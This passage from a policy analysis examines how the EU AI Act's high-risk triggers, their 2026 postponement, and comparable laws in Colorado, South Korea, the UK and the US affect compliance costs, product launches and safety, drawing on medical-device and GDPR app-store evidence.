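The researchers were right on both points, and €31 billion is not a credible figure for a law that exempts most AI from these duties. The warning about small firms is more credible. The cost of a quality management system is largely fixed, so, like the cost of an MDR certificate, it burdens a company with a single product most. The extra cost should be smaller for medical software, because device makers need such a system for every class of device and can add the AI requirements to it.

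There is little newer evidence. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The 2021 study's €29,000 falls inside that range, so the range may restate the older estimate. All these numbers are forecasts, because no provider can report what it actually paid until the duties apply. Device makers have already reported what they paid under the MDR.

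### Why the EU postponed the duties in 2026

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of simplifications to EU digital law. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it in June, and the Council held its final vote on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues (2026). The text came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start.

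Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards, which are technical norms that providers can follow to show that they comply with the law, and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to the recitals, these problems made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but the recitals give no figure.

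Many systems may remain exempt from the duties for longer than that. The Act exempts any high-risk system that is on the market before the start date, including later copies of the same model, until its design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The delay therefore gives providers 16 more months to launch Annex III systems that qualify for the exemption. Like the MDR's rules for legacy devices, the exemption favours products that their makers leave unchanged. But an AI app still in Class I under the MDR's transition rules loses that protection at the end of 2028 and then needs a certificate, even if the AI Act still exempts it.

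The omnibus also made the duties lighter for smaller firms. They can use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept, and small and medium-sized companies can meet parts of the quality management requirement more simply.

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. The Act's duties apply directly to products under Section A laws, which include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). For products under Section B laws, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the AI requirements come through the sector's own law. Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

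The case for keeping medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules is that the Act addresses risks that older product laws were not designed for, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. According to the recitals, its requirements complement device law without duplicating it. The TÜV-Verband has also warned against exempting devices.

Device makers can object that the MDR already requires risk management, clinical evidence and surveillance after sale, which means much of the work overlaps even if the purposes differ. The recitals justify the change for machinery by the sector's "specific nature" and the need for simpler rules. They don't explain why the same reasons wouldn't apply to devices, whose makers face a stricter law with more overlap.

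To reduce duplication, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidance on combining the two sets of rules. The Commission's separate proposal to reform the MDR would go further by moving medical devices to Section B. Such devices would still be high-risk, but their AI requirements would come through device law. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into that sector's law by August 2028. A similar arrangement for devices could give makers a single rulebook without necessarily reducing their requirements.

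The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk AI. The text supports the first point for the list route, where the uses in Annex III and the main duties are nearly the same as before. The delay was partly a response to missing standards, which changing the categories would not have supplied. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

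### Colorado, South Korea and limits based on computing power

Other lawmakers have tried different triggers.

| Law | What triggers the heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | AI that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended |
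| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Computing power used to train the model | As above |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Computing power used to train the model, among other criteria | In force since August 2025 |

Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature acted after criticism that these duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops both duties but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay the new law's start,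 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new statute, which law firms describe as narrower, mainly narrows the duties it imposes. The 2024 law also defined high-risk systems by their role in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the replacement "retains broad applicability" across such decisions. A second way to deal with a broad trigger, then, is to keep it and make compliance cheaper, as Colorado did.

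South Korea's law requires human oversight of high-impact AI in areas that include healthcare and nuclear safety. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that start-ups found the law's wording vague. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines. The news site AlgeriaTech reports instead that only the fines are on hold, until 22 January 2027, and that officials can still inspect companies and order changes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used the implementing decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its scope.

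The same Korean law has a separate trigger for "high-performance" AI, whose developers must take safety measures. According to AlgeriaTech, the threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (calculations) used in training. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is ten times lower, at 10^25. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it can tell whether the rules apply far earlier than a company that has to work out whether its product counts as a hiring tool.

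Training at that scale costs so much that these limits apply to only a few large firms. A migraine app built on such a model isn't covered, because the start-up that built it did not train the model. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how people use a system. A small model can reject job applicants unfairly, and no compute limit would cover it. The two kinds of trigger address different dangers, and South Korea and the EU use both.

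A compute limit doesn't guarantee an outside check either. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the strictest duties on the largest models depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

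## What broad AI triggers would do to deployment and safety

A start-up that ranks job applicants will be high-risk under the AI Act, but in most cases it will never pay or wait for a notified body. It will therefore probably face only some of the burdens that medical software makers faced. Makers of medical AI will face nearly all of them, because their products' high-risk status depends on Rule 11.

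| Cost in medical software | Hiring, credit and other Annex III AI | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs that weigh on small products | Carry over | Carry over, though the MDR already requires much of the work |
| Queues for assessors | Don't carry over, except for some biometrics | Carry over |
| Fees for updates | No fee, but the provider repeats its own assessment | Carry over |
| Avoidance by description | Carries over in part | Carries over |
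| Withdrawal of products with little revenue | Probably carries over on a smaller scale | Carries over |

The evidence from medical software applies to AI most clearly on fixed costs. The lower figures in the 2021 study for the Commission imply that a firm without a quality management system would spend about €577,000 over five years: €193,000 to set one up, €355,000 to run it and €29,000 on the AI system itself. The median device maker pays about €200,000 over the same period for a quality-system certificate and its upkeep. The comparison exaggerates the burden of the AI Act, because few firms start from nothing and lawmakers have since simplified the requirement for smaller firms.

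Queues for medical AI could get worse in 2028. The AI Act's duties for devices start on 2 August, and the last legacy software needs its MDR certificate by the end of December. The European Commission already complains that renewals come in peaks that take assessors away from new products. Two deadlines within five months could have the same effect, especially if some notified bodies still lack their AI designation by then.

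Updates will probably cost less under the AI Act than under the MDR. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but most Annex III providers carry it out themselves, and changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The largest single compliance cost for medical software, a €500,000 clinical study, has no equivalent for a hiring tool. The provider has to test its system for accuracy and bias, but it can often do this on past records. However, the AI Act's duties on deployers may lead some employers to use a spreadsheet instead. The surveys of device makers can't show how large this effect is.

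Most AI start-ups also build on a general-purpose model from a much larger company, which few makers of medical software did in 2021. If that company has clearly excluded high-risk uses, it can withhold its technical documents, and the start-up must then test the model from outside to show that its product is sound.

### A broad and a narrow trigger compared

A hypothetical example helps show when a broad trigger is worth these costs. Suppose companies want to launch 2,000 AI systems, 100 of which would cause serious harm. A broad trigger based on a system's purpose catches 90 of the dangerous systems and 570 harmless ones. A narrow trigger that also looks at signs of real danger catches 70 dangerous systems and 95 harmless ones. A fifth of the harmless systems caught are never launched.

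| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Harmless systems caught | 570 | 95 | 475 |
| All systems caught | 660 | 165 | 495 |
| Harmless systems never launched | 114 | 19 | 95 |

Only 20 of the 495 extra systems that the broad trigger catches are dangerous. That is about one in 25, slightly below the one in 20 among all 2,000 systems. The broad trigger still does better than picking at random from the 1,835 systems that the narrow trigger misses, of which only about one in 61 is dangerous.

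The broad trigger is worth having if

*20 × H > 95 × V + 400 × K*

where *H* is the harm that the duties prevent per dangerous system, *V* the value lost with each harmless system that never launches, and *K* the cost of compliance per system. Of the 495 extra systems, 95 never launch, so 400 pay. Dividing by 20 gives *H > 4.75 × V + 20 × K*. If the 95 firms pay in full before they give up, all 495 count and the last term becomes 24.75 × *K*.

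The table shows how much harm the duties must prevent per dangerous system, for two values of *V* and three compliance costs from the earlier estimates.

| Compliance cost per system | Each lost system is worth €100,000 | Each lost system is worth €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| €29,000 (system requirements only) | €1.1 million | €5.3 million |
| €200,000 (like a median device certificate over five years) | €4.5 million | €8.8 million |
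| €577,000 (new quality management system, run for five years) | €12.0 million | €16.3 million |

A credit-scoring tool that wrongly refuses loans to 2,000 people, at a cost of €1,000 each, does €2 million of harm. If the duties prevent half of it, the broad trigger roughly breaks even in the cheapest case in the table and costs more than it saves in all the others. For a tool that wrongly refuses 50,000 people, the savings cover the costs in every case. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of people affected, which a trigger based on purpose alone doesn't take into account.

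In the example, a fifth of systems are abandoned whatever compliance costs. That share is close to the 23% of software makers in Svempe's survey who had cancelled a planned launch because of the MDR, but it is probably too high where compliance is cheap. If a tenth are abandoned instead, the lowest threshold falls only from €1.1 million to about €0.9 million, because most of that cost comes from the systems that do launch.

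A broad trigger can prevent less harm than a narrow one even if compliance costs nothing. If the same number of officials has to cover 660 systems instead of 165, each file gets a quarter of the time. The broad trigger catches 90 dangerous systems and the narrow one catches 70, so the broad trigger prevents less harm if officials become more than 22% less effective per dangerous system. Its advantage also disappears if developers keep 20 of the 90 dangerous systems out of the broad trigger by changing their descriptions, while none avoid the narrow one.

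### Android apps before and after the GDPR

The best-known evidence on software outside medicine concerns the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR covers nearly every app that handles Europeans' personal data, so it has no high-risk trigger like the AI Act's. It is still a useful comparison for the AI Act's list route, because app makers check their own compliance without needing an assessor's approval.

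*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. About a third of all available apps left in the three quarters around the start of GDPR, and new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left the market had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage on average, so few people will have missed them. But the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the higher costs stopped future hits along with the failures. In terms of the example above, *V* is small for an abandoned old product and could be large for one that is never launched.

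Using a model of consumer demand, the economists estimate that the GDPR would reduce the benefit to app users by about 32% in the long run, assuming the missing apps were a random selection. Privacy improved somewhat. About 44% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission after the law took effect, compared with roughly 50% before, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR affected apps all over the world. Within a year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left, but in six distant countries, including Japan and India, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole market was affected. The similar rates would fit just as well if something other than the GDPR had removed the apps.

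Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google caused the drop in the number of Play Store apps. It announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store had never had a clean-up on this scale. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop in the number of apps in its store.

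The critics are largely right about the exits. By their account, the Play Store lost more than 600,000 apps between late March and the end of April 2018, stayed level for some weeks, then lost another 750,000 from 19 May until October. The GDPR explains the first fall poorly, though some developers may have left early. The economists point out that the apps that left had received few updates and were more likely to request sensitive data, but a clean-up by Google would explain both patterns just as well.

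The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to causes other than the GDPR. New apps also fell by half on Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's policies can't have caused. But the fall began on both stores before the GDPR applied, and Apple's total had been shrinking since 2016, so a maturing market could account for some of it. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but by less than 47%.

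The same study includes an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, which bears more directly on what developers decide. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The sample excluded developers who had left the business, and respondents may have blamed the law for other problems. The figures count developers, not apps, so they can't replace the one-fifth figure in the example. But they suggest that duties can stop launches even when nobody outside the company checks compliance.

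The GDPR applied to existing apps from the first day, whereas the AI Act exempts systems already on the market from its high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. So there should be no wave of exits when those duties start. Most of the loss would come from new systems that nobody launches. The Android study found this kind of loss more harmful than exits, and it is also much harder to count.

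### How developers would probably respond

Some of these responses have already occurred in medical software. For AI outside medicine they are all predictions, because the duties haven't started.

| Response | In medical software | In hiring, credit and other Annex III AI |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature that meets the trigger | Observed in interviews with makers | Inferred |
| Rely on large suppliers | Inferred from American device data | Inferred |
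| Build tools in-house | Inferred | Inferred, with less reason to do it |
| Add human sign-off to escape the category | Inferred | Inferred, and often no help |

Removing features is the most likely of these, because it costs little and the law allows it. A recruitment company can keep the function that puts CVs into a common format and drop the one that scores applicants. Applicants gain if the scores were unfair, but the recruiter still has to choose, and may now do so in a hurry or by pasting the CVs into a general chatbot. Using a chatbot this way could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, though few small employers would realise it.

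Large suppliers should gain because they can spread a fixed cost over many products and customers. When the FDA lowered device classes in the US, firms with the least experience gained far more than established ones, and stricter classification should have the opposite effect. Buyers could strengthen this effect. A bank or public employer that must document its use of a system has good reason to prefer a vendor with a legal department, and some may ask for an outside audit that the law doesn't require. The effect on safety would be mixed because a large supplier can afford better testing, but a fault in its product affects every customer at once.

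Hospitals have a legal reason to write their own software, because the MDR exempts it from review by a notified body. Employers and banks have no such exemption under the AI Act, which also covers systems that companies develop for their own use. They might still prefer internal tools, because outsiders rarely see them and authorities will find them harder to check. That preference would result from weak enforcement, not from the trigger's wording.

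Legislators should watch human sign-off most closely among the responses to broad triggers. It doesn't exempt a system that profiles people, but the provider of any other Annex III system can argue that the system only prepares an assessment for a person to make. Under Colorado's test, a company can similarly argue that a tool doesn't "materially influence" a decision if staff may reject its suggestions.

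British hospitals already use products close to such a line. "Ambient voice" tools listen to a consultation and write the notes. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK regulator treats tools as outside device law if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. There is no sign that makers added the review to escape regulation. But HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, says in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* that the risks of these tools to patients are not fully understood, and it has started an investigation. A tired doctor might approve a summary that leaves out an allergy, and the patient could be harmed.

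### Cheaper designs and what they give up

The UK is working on the most detailed alternative to a broad category with one heavy set of duties. British device law still derives from the old EU directives, so it does not include Rule 11, and makers can place much of their software in Class I themselves. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission to rethink the rules for AI in healthcare. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 on 6 October. The government has set out first steps, but most of the recommendations have yet to be implemented.

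HTN reports the commission's view that regulators know little about the risks and benefits of AI products because makers declare so many of them to be Class I, and that some may need more oversight before use than registration. The commission wants classification to reflect clinical risk while staying proportionate for low-risk devices. It didn't conclude that Britain was better off without Rule 11. In an earlier round of evidence, 73% of respondents thought the existing rules were not sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Respondents were self-selected, and their opinions don't measure how many patients Class I software has harmed. The result does count against the idea that the old system worked well for software and that only the EU's reform caused the problems.

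One of the commission's main proposals is staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first be used under close supervision and strict limits, and its maker would earn fuller authorisation by showing how it performs. This exposes fewer people to an undetected fault, but early users get a product with less evidence behind it than a full assessment would require. It may also save little time. If a tenth of the eventual users get a sound app during a 15-month first stage, the average user still misses 13.5 months of benefit instead of 15. The main advantage is better evidence, because the maker learns how the product performs with ordinary patients.

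Staged access also needs a supervisor. The commission has in mind hospitals and other healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. That suits a program that reads scans, but the migraine app is sold to people at home, and no hospital supervises its first users. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

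Agreed plans for updates reduce the burden of reassessment, which is heavier for software than for other devices. The maker describes in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them, and the assessor approves the plan. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the maker can then release updates within the agreed scope without a full reassessment. British law doesn't yet provide for such plans, though the MHRA supports them.

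Approving a plan for future changes in advance gives up outside review of each new version. If the plan's test misses a problem, it can miss the same problem in every later version. A mole-checking app tested mostly on photographs of pale skin could pass each round while getting steadily worse for everyone else. Plans are safest where the maker has a large, varied and independently chosen set of cases with known answers, and an assessor could require such a set before approving a plan.

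Duties that apply after launch delay makers the least. The commission wants monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life, a public search tool for safety information, and fines for makers who break the rules. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in British hospitals, says that performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company sells the monitoring that the commission recommends, but its claim is plausible because hospitals' scanners and patients change.

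Monitoring doesn't protect the first people harmed, and it works only if someone notices the harm. A rejected job applicant never sees the other candidates and can't tell a biased score from a fair one, so complaints will reveal little about hiring tools. Someone has to analyse the tools' logs for differences between groups. But the employer holds the logs and the provider understands the model, so this analysis could easily go undone.

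Exempting small firms would remove the fixed cost for the companies it burdens most, but it would also remove most of the oversight. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 makers of medical technology in Europe, 90% of them small or medium-sized. If small AI firms made only half of all systems, and theirs were as risky as anyone else's, an exemption would release 45 of the 90 dangerous systems that the broad trigger catches in the example. A small company can also reach very many users with an app. The AI Act's simpler forms for small firms and the fee reductions in the EU's device reform reduce safety much less, because the duties or checks remain.

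Some problems may not need a trigger. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* suggests that governance, oversight or training might address some concerns better than national rules. For example, a hospital can decide who may use a chatbot for letters without a change in the law. This approach relies on organisations managing AI well, and small clinics have the least time to do so.

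These designs change how much a category costs but don't settle how many products it should cover. Suppose lighter duties halve a €200,000 compliance cost and cut the share of systems abandoned from a fifth to a tenth. If each lost system is worth €100,000, the harm that the duties must prevent per dangerous system to justify their cost falls from €4.5 million to about €2.5 million. This makes the broad trigger easier to justify, as long as the lighter duties still prevent at least 55% of the harm that the full duties would.

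A law can also combine the two triggers. The 165 systems that the narrow trigger catches would get the full duties, and the other 495 would only have to register, keep basic documents and report serious incidents. If these lighter duties cost €5,000 per system and no developers left the market because of them, they would break even by preventing about €124,000 of harm for each of the 20 dangerous systems among the 495. Nobody would examine those 20 before launch, so the benefit would depend on how quickly incident reports led to action.

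The first evidence on that may come from Britain. On the day the government responded to recommendations on AI in healthcare, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods with real products. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this phase will focus on surveillance after launch and managing AI devices safely throughout their life.

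## Where developers choose to launch

A company that finds the EU's rules too burdensome can launch elsewhere and bring its product to Europe later or never. American medical device companies used to do the reverse, often launching first in Europe because the old directives let them sell sooner than the FDA did.

### When Europe came first

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), the survey behind the FDA cost figures quoted earlier, is also the best-known evidence on launch order. It covered 204 American device companies. Of these, 75% rated their experience with European regulators as excellent or very good, compared with 16% for the FDA. On average, their devices reached American patients two years after patients in other countries.

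The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Trade associations and venture capital investors supported the survey, and only 204 of 1,023 companies answered, according to MPO's *Land of the Free?* An FDA spokesman quoted in FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010) called the comparison unfair, because companies approach the FDA earlier in development than they approach European assessors. For low- and moderate-risk devices, firms that discussed a clinical study with the FDA before filing reported 31 months from first contact to clearance, against 7 months in Europe, but the American average was only 10 months when counted from the first filing. The stents that Grennan and Town studied reached Europe about ten months before the United States, which also suggests a gap well short of two years.

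Medical AI devices also tended to launch in Europe first. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* cites counts by Muehlematter and colleagues of 240 machine-learning devices that got a CE mark between 2015 and 2020 and 222 that the FDA approved. Of the 124 devices they found on both markets, 80 had reached Europe first.

### More firms now start in the United States

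MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports which market device makers would choose for a new product's first approval now, and which they would have chosen before the MDR applied.

| First choice | Large makers, before | Large makers, now | Small makers, before | Small makers, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| US | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |

MedTech Europe writes that most large makers now choose the US, but the figure is 44%. The makers reported both their past and current choices in spring 2024, so the "before" columns rely on memory, which annoyance with the MDR may have biased. The sample could also understate the shift because it mostly leaves out firms that had given up on Europe. Of the 138 device makers who took part, 93% had already moved at least some products to the MDR.

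BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025) covers 245 manufacturers, most of them German. In summer 2025, 40% said they no longer put innovations on the EU market because of the MDR or the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests. More than half of those launched elsewhere, most often in the US. The 40% could include companies that held back a single product, since the associations' summary describes firms that "have not launched innovative products in the EU". A safer conclusion is that at least a fifth of the firms have sent some innovations elsewhere. Almost 70% had kept their research in the EU over the previous five years, so launching abroad usually didn't mean moving research abroad.

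BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* reports even stronger intentions, with 89% of companies saying they would prioritise US approval from then on, based on a survey of 104 company leaders. By May 2025, political and economic developments were leading companies to reconsider which market should come first, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Euro Convergence*.

Product counts only partly agree with the surveys. Antonissen and colleagues found that new CE-marked radiology AI products fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022. Over the same three years, the FDA authorised 347 radiology AI devices, up from 118 in the previous four years (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). In intensive care, however, the EU matched the US for new authorisations in both 2022 and 2023. Freyer, Buch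 and colleagues (2026, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*) counted 27 AI devices for intensive care in the US and 15 in the EU, with only six on both markets. The makers of the other 30 had so far chosen only one of the two markets, so those devices have no launch order to compare.

### How much of the shift is due to regulation

The US is the largest market for medical devices (Goodwin, *US Emerging as Top Global Medtech Destination*, 2025). It was already the largest in 2010, when firms preferred to launch first in Europe, so market size alone can't explain why that preference changed. But it affects how much extra delay it takes to change where a company launches first.

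Suppose a small company can afford only one application at a time. Let *E* and *U* be its monthly margins in Europe and the US, and *x* and *y* the months it has to wait in each. If it starts in Europe, it forgoes *E × x* there and *U × (x + y)* in the US. If it starts in the US, it forgoes *U × y* there and *E × (x + y)* in Europe. Starting in Europe costs it less if

*E × y > U × x*

The table assumes a 10-month wait in the US.

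| Wait in Europe | Europe first as long as |
|---|---|
| None, as for a Class I app under the MDD | Always |
| 7 months, the 2010 average | The US margin is below 1.4 times the European one |
| 15 months, typical under the MDR | The US margin is below two-thirds of the European one |

Under the MDD, the maker of the migraine app could sell in Europe as soon as its file was ready, so it had good reason to start there. With the app in Class IIa, the maker should start in the US unless it would earn at least 1.5 times as much in Europe. If the FDA meets its current target of about four months on average for such reviews, that threshold rises to almost four times as much.

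Without Rule 11, this app would still launch in Europe first. For software that was already in Class IIa, any change in launch order comes from the MDR's stricter procedure.

The survey results don't fully fit this calculation. Large companies can afford to apply in both markets at once, so the order should matter less to them, yet they moved to the US more than small companies did. MedTech Europe suggests that small companies find it harder to sell overseas, which the calculation leaves out.

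Laboratory tests offer a rough check on the effect of up-classification, because a new EU law sent most of them to a notified body, an outside assessor, for the first time. The share of large test makers choosing the EU for first launch fell from 85% to 45%, a bigger drop than among large device makers. Among small test makers it fell from 92% to 80%, a smaller drop than among small device makers. Requiring outside assessment for most tests therefore had no consistent extra effect, although the deadlines for tests come later and some firms may not have felt the change yet.

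Some of the shift is due to improvements in the US. The FDA had set out to become the first choice for makers of novel devices. MedTech Dive reports that almost two-thirds of them met the FDA's test, which counts firms that launch in the US first or in the US and another major market at the same time. In BCG's survey, 64% of American respondents thought the FDA was adapting well to digital technology, while 34% of European respondents thought the same of their own authorities.

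Payment gives developers reasons to favour either market. BCG lists pressure on prices in Europe among the reasons why the EU has become less attractive. But MedCity News notes that executives in BCG's survey were also unhappy with American reimbursement, and Makower told a US Senate committee that devices wait 5.7 years on average after FDA authorisation for adequate payment. German insurers, by contrast, pay for some health apps while their makers are still gathering evidence. The developer of a prescription app might therefore do better to start in Germany despite the notified body requirement, though this advantage doesn't extend to apps that consumers buy themselves.

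### The American route for software

Most medical software in the US is in Class II and reaches the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is equivalent to a device already on sale. That earlier device, the predicate, must have the same intended use. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk product with no predicate can take the De Novo route, which creates a device type that later makers can cite. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 AI devices that took this route had created types under which the FDA later cleared 181 more.

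A product may be only loosely similar to its predicate, which need not use AI. Freyer and colleagues describe three intensive-care products whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and kinds of image.

Some software needs no clearance because US law doesn't treat it as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's record, must give recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor could meet all four, but it is in Class IIa in the EU. This is probably the biggest difference between the two systems for moderate-risk software.

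The FDA widened the gap in January 2026. It said in revised guidance that it won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its guidance on wellness products, revised at the same time, lets more wearables estimate values such as blood pressure without clearance if their makers sell them only for wellness.

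The exclusion doesn't cover a mole-checking app, because it analyses an image, or the migraine app, because its users are patients. The migraine app's maker would have to file a 510(k) or rely on the FDA's policy of not enforcing the rules for some low-risk apps. That policy covers apps that list possible conditions from a checklist of symptoms, and the EU would generally regard such apps as devices.

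The FDA's fees are also lower. In the 2025 fiscal year it charged $24,335 for a standard 510(k) and $9,280 a year to register a facility. One 510(k) and five years of registration come to about $71,000 at those rates, less than half the median fees of a notified body. A major change can require another 510(k), but under final guidance from December 2024, makers of AI devices can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for future updates.

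### Why the American count has no European equivalent

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by the end of June 2026, and 96.2% had come through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA added 335 devices in 2025, compared with 18 in 2016. The EU has no equivalent list, so Freyer and colleagues had to search for European products by hand.

The American figure is a count of authorisations, so it can include several versions of the same product. Alshahrani merged the repeats and got 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems with built-in AI, which a list of European software would leave out. The FDA finds entries mainly by searching for AI terms in its own documents, and it warns that the list is not exhaustive.

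The list also omits some products. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) found no Class I devices among its 1,357 entries at the start of 2026. The list also leaves out decision support software that Congress excluded from device regulation. European registers, by contrast, include products that their makers certified themselves.

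Most of the apparent gap between the US and the EU in the number of AI products can come from how the products are counted. In 2023 the FDA's list had 531 radiology entries, while Antonissen and colleagues counted 173 CE-marked radiology products, about a third as many. But *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, which used databases of products on sale, found 229 AI products with FDA clearance and 214 with a CE mark.

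### AI products that reached the EU late

Several well-known AI products outside medicine have also reached Europe late or with parts missing.

| Product | Launched elsewhere | Reached the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with text chat only at first | Data protection |
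| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes developers based in the EU | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's live translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Held back at launch | Privacy or device law |

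Google postponed Bard's planned June 2023 launch in the EU after the Irish data protection authority said the company hadn't given it enough information about privacy. A year later, Meta paused its European AI plans after the same authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta then blamed unpredictable European regulation when it withheld its image-capable models from the EU, and it kept the exclusion for Llama 4.

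Apple's delays involve a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals. Apple said this could weaken its users' privacy and security. Apple had opposed the law and had an interest in showing customers its drawbacks, but the pattern of the delay supports its account. EU regulators had designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the Act but not the Mac's, and Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024. Most Europeans also lost less than the dates suggest, because Apple added German, French, Italian and Spanish worldwide only when it launched on European iPhones.

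High-risk categories weren't the deciding factor in any of the first five cases. That is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The companies are also among the richest in the world. Small firms are missing from any list like this one because a start-up that skips the EU doesn't issue a statement about it.

ChatGPT Health is the only product here whose delay could be due to a risk category. If it counts as a medical device in the EU, Rule 11 would almost certainly put it in Class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess it. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the delay, and privacy rules could explain it just as well.

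The five cases show how companies behave when a European rule obstructs a launch. Four of the products arrived within three to eighteen months, one of them with fewer functions, and Meta withheld only the part of Llama that caused the problem. In the Bard and Meta AI cases, an authority had objected before launch. Hiring and credit tools usually face no outside review before launch, so a rule is less likely to delay them in this way.

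### Why firms keep selling in Europe

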